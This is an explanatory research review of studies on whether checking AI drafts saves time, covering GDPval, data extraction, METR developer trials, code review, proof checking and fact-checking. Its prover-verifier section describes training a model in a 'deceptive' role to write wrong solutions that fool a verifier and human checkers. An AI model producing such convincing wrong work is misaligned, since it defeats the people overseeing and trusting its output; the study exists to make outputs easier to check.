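GPT-4o is the fastest of the four models at producing a draft and the only one that makes the expert slower. Since reviewing a draft takes about 27% as long as doing the job, a model has to produce a good draft in slightly more than 27% of cases to save any time. With o4-mini, the expert takes about as long as working alone.

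In the columns for repeated tries, the expert keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough, which takes (*M* + *R*)/*w* on average, or about 291 minutes with GPT-5. Patwardhan and colleagues think this overestimates the time, because a real expert would improve the request after each failure and review the next draft faster. But the calculation also assumes that every try at every task has the same 39% chance of success. If a model nearly always succeeds at some tasks and nearly always fails at others, experts would have to review many drafts for the tasks it nearly always fails.

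The figure for a single try has a similar problem. Models won more often on short tasks than on long ones, so the jobs that experts had to redo would be longer than average. The published ratios multiply the average failure rate by the average job length, and therefore overstate the saving. However, the paper elsewhere gives an average of 9.5 hours for the same 220 tasks, not 404 minutes. If 9.5 hours is more accurate and review times stay the same, the ratio for GPT-5 rises from 1.12 to about 1.24.

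The 109-minute review time measures a somewhat different activity, because graders ranked two or more products for a job they had never seen before. An expert who already knew the job and had a single draft to read might need much less time. But an expert who had to sign the work might check it more carefully, and would not have a professional's version next to it to show what was missing.

The assumption about fixing probably matters most. A draft counts as good enough only if a grader preferred it to an experienced professional's work, and the expert spends a full 404 minutes on every other draft. When other experts reviewed GPT-5 products that had lost, they rated about 29% of them bad or catastrophic. In another 23% of ratings they thought the model's version was better, and they found most of the rest acceptable but weaker than the human version. If the expert redid only the bad and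 catastrophic drafts, and these made up the same share of all drafts that did not win, the average would fall to about 185 minutes. The expert would be 2.2 times as fast, although some of the work would be worse than before. Many drafts also need only partial repair. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, and an expert can fix a slide's layout without repeating the analysis behind it.

By contrast, the assumption that experts catch every bad draft is too generous to the model. Pairs of graders agreed on which product was better only 71% of the time. About 3% of GPT-5's losing products, or up to 2% of all its drafts, were catastrophic, containing for example a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the formula leaves out the harm done when an expert misses a catastrophic draft. In some professions, the harm from a single one could outweigh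 months of saved time.

The formula also has no term for the time someone in an office would spend writing a request as detailed as GDPval's. Those requests explain where to find the data, how to approach the problem and what the result should look like. When the researchers cut them to 42% of their length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context.

Models have improved since then. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs its own version of the benchmark, and Claude Opus 5.5 leads the current edition. These scores rank models by the quality of their work and don't include human review time, so they can't be used to update the speed ratios. Better drafts would raise those ratios, but only to a point. If every draft were good enough and reviews still took 109 minutes, the expert would be about 3.6 times as fast, and any further gain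 would have to come from faster reviews.

### Extracting data for systematic reviews

No expert in GDPval finished a job from a model's draft, but medical researchers have tried doing so with systematic reviews, in which a team collects the studies on a question and copies details such as the number of patients, the treatment and the results into a table. The work is slow, and people make many mistakes.

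In *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of extracting data within six ongoing reviews. People either extracted all the data themselves or verified data that Claude (2.1, 3 Opus or 3.5 Sonnet) had extracted first. The comparison covered 9,341 items from 63 studies, and the people who judged the results did not know which method had produced them.

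| | Claude, then a person | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Items correct | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Items with a major error | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Share of the available data found | 89.4% | 86.5% |

The method with Claude also saved a median of 41 minutes per study. The difference in accuracy is small but larger than chance would explain, while the difference in major errors could be due to chance. So verification was at least as accurate as the usual method and faster, a combination that GDPval could only estimate.

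Most errors in both groups were omissions. When either method recorded something, it was right about 99% of the time. Omissions are harder to check because a person can compare a filled cell with the passage it came from, but must search the whole paper to confirm an empty one. Annotators who correct pre-filled labels have the same difficulty with names that the machine failed to mark.

The two methods' results matched for only 77.2% of items. With error rates of 9% and 11%, that much disagreement means the two rarely shared a recorded mistake. This is encouraging, since raters who correct a parser's output tend to keep its errors. Still, a shared mistake would be the hardest for the judges to notice. The study's preprint, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, describes the standard of comparison as "enhanced human data extraction", so that standard was not a fully independent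 answer key. The totals also don't separate the items Claude got right from those it got wrong, so they don't show how often the people checking its work caught its errors.

Gartlehner and colleagues warn that working time was hard to track consistently, but smaller studies also recorded shorter times with a model. In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, the model took 26.6 seconds per study. Human review brought the total to just under 14 minutes, 22 minutes less than extraction by a person. A randomised trial, *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, found a smaller difference, 27.5 minutes with a model against 34.5 without, which was not statistically significant. Everybody in that trial extracted everything correctly, with or without the model, so it can't show whether people accept a model's errors.

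### Experienced programmers on their own projects

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, obtained a very different result with programmers. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects were old, averaged over a million lines of code, and had strict standards for new contributions.

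The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use any AI tools they wanted, including none, or had to work without generative AI. Because the developers had defined the tasks beforehand, they could not make AI look faster by choosing easier work once they knew the condition. The 246 tasks took two hours on average. Most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

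Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine learning experts forecast even larger cuts, of 39% and 38%. The developers predicted fairly accurately which tasks would take long, but they misjudged the effect of AI. Some of them said that working with it took less effort, which might make the same amount of time feel shorter.

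The researchers labelled screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds to see how developers spent their time. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output, 4% waiting for it, and more on writing prompts and on doing nothing visible. On a two-hour task, 9% is about eleven minutes, so a study that timed only the review would have missed much of the work of using AI.

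The drafts were often not good enough to keep. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and after a rejection they either tried another prompt or gave up and reverted the changes. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before solving it himself. Three quarters said they read every line of AI-generated code, and more than half often had to make major changes to it. This process resembles GDPval's scenario of repeated tries, except that each developer also decided when to stop.

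Careless work does not seem to explain the result. The measured time included changes developers made after a colleague reviewed their code, and code quality was similar in both conditions. Developers wrote more code per task with AI, so they may sometimes have done more than the task required, but those who said AI had led them to expand their tasks slowed down less than the others.

### The follow-up trial

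The 19% figure was measured with tools from the first half of 2025. Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools, including coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can complete a whole task on their own. The second trial had 57 developers, ten of them from the first, and more than 800 tasks.

This time the estimates pointed to a speedup. Returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. METR considers the data only very weak evidence of how much AI now helps, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted.

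Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, and some declined to participate for that reason. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him twenty. The gains from AI would have been largest on such tasks. Another developer completed none of the tasks on which AI was not allowed. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

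The time had also become harder to measure. Developers often worked on something else while they waited for an agent, and some found it difficult to say how long the first task had taken. An hour in which an agent works alone delays the result but is not an hour of human effort.

METR believes the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates, and that AI speeds up developers more in early 2026 than it did a year earlier. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis of the data, explores how much the missing tasks and developers could change the result. METR's overall estimate is a 6% speedup. The reanalysis reaches 20% under assumptions chosen to favour large gains among the missing cases, but its author does not present this figure as a best guess.

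The first trial also had this problem. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he withheld important or daunting tasks because he didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. He also left out large, open-ended work on new projects. The slowdown therefore applies most clearly to small, well-defined tasks in familiar code.

### Who reviews the extra work

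Both trials timed the person writing the code. In most companies, a colleague has to check it too. Programmers submit their changes as **pull requests**, which others can comment on and approve before somebody merges them into the product. If AI helps programmers write code faster, reviewers have more to read.

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed this process at a software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer had told staff to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company paid for AI tools without limits and gave the researchers its records on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, about 90% of pull requests were labeled as written by AI.

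The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3, a 2.09-fold increase. Not all of this was due to AI, since other things changed in the same period. He and colleagues compared developers before and after they started using AI, relative to coworkers in the same months, and estimated a 1.46-fold increase. The exact size is uncertain because the company had not assigned the tools at random, and one of the more cautious methods gave an increase too small to distinguish from chance. The changes had become larger on average, so developers are unlikely to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

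The total number of pull requests grew even more, to 3.1 times the earlier level, because more people were submitting them. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times the earlier level, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

The number of pull requests with no human review grew more than these percentages suggest. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, the same team later produced 310. About 11 of the 100 had no human review, compared with about 99 of the 310, a ninefold increase. The share of pull requests on which a person wrote at least one comment also fell, from 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull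 requests a month but approved twice as many without comment as before. With twice the load, reviewers probably had less time to read each pull request carefully, though some may still have done so before approving without comment.

There was no large decline in visible quality. The company merged 85% of pull requests, down slightly from 91%. Reverts, which undo earlier changes and are a sign that something went wrong, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. Soon after merging AI-written code, developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature.

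Merges and reverts are weak measures of quality, as He and colleagues point out. A merge shows only that the change passed review, and reviews had become more lenient or automated. A change is reverted only if somebody notices a problem, and some security holes or badly organised code may go unnoticed for years. The figures are good evidence against a sudden rise in obvious failures, but they don't measure what share of errors the remaining reviewers caught.

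When AI-written pull requests did get a human review, they took about 20% longer to go from the first review to the merge and received about 9% more comments, for the same author, month and size of change. They did not go through more rounds of revision, but *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code needed 11.8% more rounds.

The loss of human review may also come from a few very active people who submit a lot of AI-written code and get little of it reviewed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 AI organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that had no traces of AI, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which would fit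 this explanation.

### Why the results differ

Part of the explanation is how often the draft was usable. The customised ChatGPT matched human extraction on about 90% of items, so the person checking it could leave most of them unchanged. METR's developers rejected more than half of the suggestions they got. Each rejected suggestion also wasted the time spent asking for it, whereas a wrong cell in a table doesn't affect the others.

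How much time a draft saves also depends on what the expert already knows, because that determines how long the job takes without help. In METR's first trial, AI slowed developers more on tasks they knew well. One developer who had never used a particular feature of the version-control program Git thought that AI had saved him three hours, while another said that no agent could beat him in the part of the code he maintained. The company's records fit this pattern. Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, which was not statistically significant. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age alone may not explain the difference. Researchers who extract data, by contrast, usually have to read an unfamiliar study whether or not they use AI, and a draft can save them much of the search.

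Experts also know things that nobody has written down. A developer in METR's trial explained that one line of code had to stay because of an unusual backward-compatibility case, which the model could not know about. An expert can add such knowledge to the request or while correcting the draft, but either takes time. GDPval's experts had already put it into the request, and in data extraction almost everything relevant is in the published study. Both settings are therefore more favourable to a model than work on an old program.

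The studies also measured different things. GDPval's speed ratios combine logged review times with an assumption about fixing. Gartlehner and colleagues timed the extraction and its verification, while METR timed the whole task from the first prompt to the final correction. He and colleagues counted finished changes, so no single figure includes both the hours authors saved and the extra hours reviewers needed.

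The largest reported gains come from surveys. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR (2026) also had a language model read transcripts of seven staff members' work with Claude Code and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, which METR treats as a soft upper limit on the real gain.

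One reason to doubt such figures is that people misjudge time, as the first trial showed. Another is that people use models for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that some AI-written code would not have been worth writing by hand, so counting the hours it would have taken overstates the benefit. For example, a researcher might have a model build an interactive dashboard in ten minutes that would otherwise have taken two days. If the project did not need a dashboard, nobody would have built it by hand, so using the model saved no time and added ten minutes to the working day.

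## Checking worked solutions in mathematics

GDPval's graders often disagreed about which of two pieces of office work was better. Mathematicians disagree much less about whether an answer is right, and anyone with the answer key can mark a school problem in seconds. But a model can reach the right answer through a wrong step, and a grader can't find that error by checking the answer against the key.

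Suppose a bus has 64 seats and 16 passengers, and a model has to say what percentage of the seats they fill. It writes:

1. The passengers fill 16/64 of the seats.
2. Cancelling the 6 on top with the 6 below leaves 1/4.
3. 1/4 is 25%.

To check the final answer of 25%, a person only needs to see that a quarter of 64 is 16. To check every step, the person has to read the argument, which fails at step 2 because the 6s it cancels are digits, not factors. The same method would turn 13/39 into 1/9 instead of 1/3. To correct the first wrong step, the person divides 16 and 64 by 16. Step 3 can stay as it is only because step 2 happened to produce the right fraction. With 13 passengers on a bus with 39 seats, everything after step 2 would have to change too.

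Checking the final answer is enough for a bus company that wants one number, but someone who plans to reuse the method needs to check the steps. In a proof, the conclusion is known from the start, so only the steps are left to check.

### Labelling olympiad solutions step by step

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models check each other's mathematics. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote step-by-step solutions to 80 recent problems from ten competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The researchers kept 200 solutions, with 1,860 steps in total. Most of the problems were open-ended, so a checker could not just compare the final answer with a key.

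Human experts, most of them with advanced degrees, then labelled every step as right or wrong. They had the official solutions to refer to. To count as right, a step had to be both true and justified, and it could not rely on an earlier mistake. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input. The experts marked the step as wrong, while one of the models tested as a checker accepted it. Reviewers then went over the labels in three further rounds.

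All this took more than 500 hours, or at least 2.5 hours per solution and 16 minutes per step. That time covers the first labelling and three reviews. If these took equally long, one careful reading of a solution would take just under 40 minutes.

Contestants at the IMO have two sessions of four and a half hours for six problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. That averages an hour and a half per problem, so the experts spent longer checking each solution than a contestant has to produce one. Reliable labels for such solutions therefore take a lot of time, even for experts who have a correct solution in front of them. The comparison doesn't show that checking is harder than solving, since contestants are highly selected and many of them fail.

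The labels also show that a mostly correct solution may be of little use. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were right throughout. All three models tended to start correctly and make mistakes after a few steps.

Pandit and colleagues tested 29 models on three tasks: judging a whole solution, judging each step, and finding the first wrong step. GPT-5 scored 89.7%, 86.5% and 70.6% respectively. The scores weight right and wrong items equally, so a checker that accepts everything gets 50%. For GPT-5, noticing an error was much easier than finding the first one, which a person would need to do before correcting the solution.

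Several of the weaker models came close to doing that. Pandit and colleagues published two different averages of each model's accuracy on right and wrong steps, and the two accuracies follow from them:

| Model | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps caught |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 44% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 10% |

### Do models check better than they solve?

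Pandit and colleagues also had the three models that wrote the solutions check their own work. For nearly every problem, a model labelled a larger share of steps correctly than it had got right when writing the solution. They cautiously conclude that a checker may not need to be as capable as the model it checks.

The comparison sets a low bar, however. If a share *p* of the steps is right, a checker labels this share of them correctly:

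*p*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *p*)*d*

As before, *d* is the share of wrong steps that the checker catches and *u* is the share of right steps it rejects. A checker that accepts every step has *d* = *u* = 0 and scores *p*, the same as the solver. It scores higher than the solver if it rejects more wrong steps than right ones. If most steps in a solution are wrong, even flipping a coin to accept or reject each step would be expected to beat the solver.

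The result is even weaker evidence about people. Each model checked its own solutions, whereas a person checks somebody else's work, which may be beyond them. The study treated the experts' labels as correct, so the experts' error rate is unknown, and nobody measured how often or how fast the same experts could solve the problems. The models that were better at checking were also roughly the ones that are better at hard mathematics. Pandit and colleagues suspect that a checker needs a certain level of solving ability, which would be a problem for people who supervise models more capable than themselves.

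A small open model, gpt-oss-20B, checked steps much better when it reasoned for longer before giving its labels, but taking a majority vote over as many as 16 of its quick attempts barely helped. Pandit and colleagues suggest that each step has to be followed in turn, so one long reading is more useful than many quick ones. If the same holds for people, a supervisor with an hour of human time might do better to give it to one person than to split it among ten.

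### Students who graded ChatGPT

In *Is Solving Better Than Evaluating GenAI Solutions?*, Dickey, Mertzanidis and Psomas (2026) compared students who solved problems with students who checked a model's solutions. The 220 students were taking an algorithms course at Purdue University in spring 2025. The researchers randomly assigned groups of students who normally did homework together to one of two conditions, so that one friend would not be solving a problem that another was grading.

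Each of the six homework sets had four exercises, and the first three were the same for everyone. On the fourth and hardest, half the class designed an algorithm, proved that it worked and analysed its running time. The other half had GPT-4o write a solution in ChatGPT and then graded it. They had to point out any error, explain it, and say whether it was minor or major. The halves swapped roles after the midterm exam.

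In one exercise, students had to build the longest possible roller coaster from spare parts that each climb and drop in a fixed pattern. The ride had to start and end on the ground and never go below it. A handout for teachers by Dickey and colleagues contains a typical flawed solution, which tracks only how much higher or lower each part ends than it starts. A part that drops two feet and then climbs three ends one foot higher, so this algorithm would allow it at the start, where it would run underground. That one example refutes the solution. Repairing it, which the students who graded did not have to do, takes much more work because the algorithm has to account for the lowest point of every part and consider the parts in a different order.

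| Average score | Graded ChatGPT's solutions | Solved the problems |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth exercise, homework 1–3 (out of 10) | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Fourth exercise, homework 4–6 (out of 10) | 6.7 | 4.2 |
| Midterm exam (out of 101) | 60.7 | 61.8 |
| Final exam (out of 113) | 59.1 | 58.2 |

For each exam, the columns refer to what students had done in the half of the course just before it. Neither exam showed a significant difference, nor did the exam questions that required the same idea as an earlier fourth exercise. This gives teachers only limited reassurance, because the fourth exercise was worth just a tenth of the homework points and was unlikely to have a large effect on exam results. On the related midterm question, more than half of the students in both conditions scored zero, which left little room for a difference.

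Students who graded solutions got higher homework scores than students who solved the problems, especially in the second half. But a 6.7 for grading is not clearly better than a 4.2 for solving, because the graders earned points for diagnosing an error and the solvers earned them for a working algorithm and its proof.

The researchers collected scores and survey answers but did not record time, so the study can't show whether grading was faster than solving. The higher homework scores don't indicate speed either, because students had two weeks for each set and could have spent any amount of time on it. Even if the researchers had recorded time, they would have measured only the check, *c*, and not the repair, *f*.

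The study can't show much about over-reliance either. Dickey and colleagues picked problems that GPT-4o consistently failed, so *p* was close to zero. A student who always reported a major error would usually have been right that there was one, but not about where it was. The study also can't be used to estimate *u*, because there were almost no right solutions to grade. The scores do suggest that diagnosis was hard, since the students earned only about 60% to 67% of the points even though they knew they were supposed to look for errors and had plenty of time.

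Dickey and colleagues recommend that teachers also ask for the first incorrect step and a minimal repair. An experiment could estimate every term in the formula by timing these two parts separately and including some correct solutions.

### Training a model to write checkable solutions

So far, only the checkers varied, but a developer can also train the model that writes the solutions. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI first showed why this might be necessary. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family on primary-school word problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. It solved more problems, but it began to work through each one in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible.

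The researchers call a solution *legible* if people can easily check it. To keep solutions legible, they used a large model, the prover, to write them and a much smaller one, the verifier, to check them. The verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power in its original training. The idea comes from work on interactive proofs in computer science. Each round of training went as follows:

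1. The researchers collected right and wrong solutions from the prover and sorted them by their final answers.
2. They trained the verifier to give right solutions higher scores than wrong ones.
3. They gave the prover new problems and told it at random to be helpful or deceptive. In the helpful role, it earned the most for right solutions that the verifier scored highly. In the deceptive role, it earned the most for wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly.
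4. They added the new solutions to the verifier's training data, reset both models to their starting state and began the next round.

Step 4 makes the verifier harder to fool. A trick that worked in one round becomes a training example in the next, so the deceptive prover has to find another.

The prover's reward depends on *v*, the verifier's score for a solution minus its average score for solutions to the same problem in the same role. If *v* is positive, the prover gets *v* for a solution that fits its role and −*v* for one that doesn't. If *v* is zero or negative, it gets −1 in either case. This reward puts being convincing ahead of fitting the role. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward with the opposite priority, but it worked less well. They suspect that the helpful and deceptive solutions drifted into different styles, and that the verifier learned to recognise the styles instead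 of finding errors.

To see whether people benefited too, the researchers had 75 contractors judge solutions from different stages of training. They had 45 seconds per solution and could not use a calculator or scratch paper. Each saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, and together they gave almost 16,000 verdicts.

In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the contractors made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the model trained only for right answers as on the original model's solutions, and they took longer. With the helpful prover, they became faster and more accurate from round to round, and by the end they judged its solutions about as well as the original ones. The helpful prover solved more problems than the original model, but its improvement was only about half of that from training for right answers alone. Kirchner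 and colleagues call this loss a *legibility tax*.

In the formula, switching from training for right answers to this method lowers *p*, but it also lowers *c* and leads to fewer wrong verdicts. A model trained with this method has a higher *p* than the original model, and its solutions are about as easy to check.

The experiment did not include people who solved the problems themselves. Many adults could solve a primary-school problem in 45 seconds, so checking may not have saved any time. In training, solutions were also judged only by their final answers, so the bus solution above would have counted as right. The contractors, by contrast, had to judge whether the whole solution was valid. If the researchers scored the contractors' verdicts by the final answer too, anyone who rejected the bus solution because of the cancelled 6s would have been marked wrong.

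Weaker evidence suggests that people also found the deceptive solutions harder to judge as training went on. OpenAI gives two examples for a problem in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. An early deceptive solution correctly makes Shawna 9 but then multiplies 5 by 9 and gets 36. A later one wrongly makes Shawna five times Aliya's age, which gives 15 for Shawna and 75 for her father. Its multiplications are all correct, so a person can find the error only by rereading the question.

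However, the human results on deceptive solutions come from a pilot with ten contractors. They judged the rounds in order over a month, so they may have been tired or bored by the later ones. Kirchner and colleagues describe the pilot as potentially flawed, but the paper's abstract presents its result alongside the better-supported one on helpful solutions.

They also suggested avoiding the legibility tax by having one model find the answer and training another to explain it. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) takes this approach, leaving the solver unchanged and training a second model, a translator, to rewrite its solution in a form that a weaker model can check. The paper reports more legible solutions with no loss of accuracy. It leaves tests with human checkers to future work, so it is still unknown whether people can check the rewritten solutions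 faster or more accurately.

### Hundreds of proofs at once

In June 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao thought olympiad problems were still too hard for AI, partly because training a model on long proofs would require so much grading. "You can't hire enough humans to grade those," he said, as The Decoder reported. Sixteen months later, mathematical research also had too few people to check proofs.

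On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. They form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems. Most results took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If each manuscript took three hours, one copy of the model could have produced them all in about three months, not counting time spent on problems it failed to solve, and many copies can work at once.

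Experts usually need months or years to review a major result, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Even if one specialist could review a family in a month, reviewing all 372 families would take 31 years. Several specialists could share the work, but for many of these problems only a few people in the world know the field well enough.

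The first corrections came within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after somebody found a sign error in a proof, and revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). These seventeen are 2.4% of the 722 manuscripts, but that isn't an estimate of the error rate, because it counts only the problems people noticed almost immediately and some revisions merely clarified conditions. OpenAI's staff also selected the results they thought significant, so the collection can't show how often the model is right in general.

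### What formal proof leaves to people

OpenAI also published some of the proofs in Lean, a programming language in which every step of a proof is explicit enough for a computer to check. In the bus example, the model would have to prove that equal digits in a fraction can always be cancelled. This is false, so Lean would reject any attempt. When a proof passes, people no longer need to search it for invalid steps, and *d* for this kind of error is practically 100%. When a proof fails, Lean shows where the check stopped, though that may only mean that the formal version is incomplete.

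But people still have to check that the theorem in Lean is the one they wanted. Suppose a model has to prove that there are infinitely many primes. A correct formal version is "for every number *n*, there is a prime larger than *n*". If the model instead writes "there is a number *n* and a prime larger than *n*", the numbers 2 and 3 are enough to prove it, and Lean will accept the proof. Reading the statement usually takes far less time than reading the proof, so *c* can fall a lot. In research mathematics, however, a short statement may depend on many definitions, and a person has to check those too unless they come from a library that others have already examined.

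A formal proof also doesn't establish that a result is new or important, as Techno-Science notes. It doesn't show how the model found the result either. OpenAI says nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland thinks people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

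At the time of Techno-Science's report, about 42% of the main results had a formal version. Specialists had to follow the arguments for the rest line by line, much as the experts who labelled the olympiad solutions did, but usually without an official solution for comparison.

More formal versions will reduce that work, and models can write them. According to the announcement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model itself wrote the formal proofs for ten results that OpenAI released in August. This saves mathematicians a lot of tedious work. But if a model misunderstands a problem, it may make the same mistake in the manuscript and in the formal statement. The two versions would then agree, and Lean would accept a proof of the wrong theorem.

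## Fact-checking sentences with a model's evidence, reasoning or verdict

Lean can check a proof, but for most sentences that a language model writes, somebody has to find a source, read it and decide whether it supports the sentence. A second model can do part of this work by finding sources, explaining what they show, or giving a verdict of true or false. Researchers have varied how much of the model's output people see before they give their own verdict.

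With only two possible verdicts, correcting a wrong one takes almost no time, and accuracy on model errors equals the detection rate *d*.

### Passages or an explanation

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, used claims that online workers had written from Wikipedia articles with the aim of fooling other people. Half of the claims were true. Each of the 80 participants judged 20 claims in one of five conditions, with 16 participants per condition:

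- the claim on its own, with a request not to search the web
- ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, about 1,900 words in total, that a search program had selected
- a short explanation from ChatGPT, based on the same paragraphs, that included a verdict
- two explanations from ChatGPT, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false
- the single explanation together with the ten paragraphs

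ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 at the time, and its verdicts were right for 78% of the claims.

| Shown with the claim | Seconds per claim | Accuracy | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Ten paragraphs | 152 | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 61 | 74% | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | – | about 69% | 73% | 56% |
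| Explanation and paragraphs | 162 | about 77% | 87% | 43% |

(The two approximate figures follow from the columns to their right.)

People given an explanation took a minute per claim and were about as accurate as people given the paragraphs, who took two and a half minutes. The group with paragraphs is a fairer comparison for time than the group that saw only the claim, which had nothing else to read and was mostly guessing. A program had already done the searching, so the study doesn't show how long it takes to fact-check a claim from scratch.

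When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation gave the right verdict 35% of the time, compared with 49% for people who had no help and 50% for random guessing. This is over-reliance in the strict sense, though its size is uncertain. Each condition had only 16 participants, who each saw four or five claims that ChatGPT got wrong, so the 14-point gap has a standard error of about 8 points.

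Participants spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with right ones, which suggests that the wrong ones didn't make them suspicious. When they rejected a wrong explanation, it was most often because it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT said it was false that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then said he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes this obvious, which would take away the easiest way to catch a wrong explanation.

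Participants also rejected 13% of the correct explanations, often because of something they thought they knew. One relied on a memory from a tour of Alcatraz. As a result, people with an explanation were less accurate overall than ChatGPT alone, which was right 78% of the time.

Showing people explanations for and against each claim reduced over-reliance on ChatGPT. Their accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on claims ChatGPT got wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% on claims it got right, because they had to choose between two arguments and the wrong one could be convincing. One false claim ranked Joe Torre third in baseball history for wins as a manager. He is fifth, but when asked to argue for the claim, ChatGPT wrote that he was third, and a reader without the source could not tell which side had made up the number.

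If people's accuracy in each case stayed as in the table, explanations would lead to more right answers than the paragraphs whenever the model was right more than about 70% of the time. Below that, the paragraphs would lead to more right answers, although they take much longer to read.

### Keeping the model's verdict when it is confident

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a larger study from Google DeepMind, used 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, then called Bard, gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three specially trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the study treated the majority label as correct.

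The researchers trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to check such sentences. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, copied the most relevant quotes, explained what they meant for each claim, and gave a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence. The model's verdicts were 87.7% accurate, compared with an average of 75.1% for online raters who did their own research.

People could still be useful even though the model was much better overall, because it was worse than people on the sentences it was unsure about, and the researchers could identify those sentences. They ran the model 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted attempts, which left about 33. They took the majority answer as the verdict and the share of attempts that agreed with it as the confidence. If 20 of 33 attempts ended in "accurate", the verdict was "accurate" with a confidence of 61%.

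Jain and colleagues kept the model's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used human verdicts for the other 280 sentences, on which the model was right only about 60% of the time. This method, which they call *confidence-based hybridization*, raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3% with a majority vote of unaided raters and to 91.3% with a majority vote of raters who saw the model's evidence. Neither the model nor the raters reached 91.3% alone, so this is a case of complementarity.

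The model alone got about 169 of the 280 sentences right, and the raters with evidence got about 237. However, the researchers chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the result, so the gain could be somewhat smaller on new sentences.

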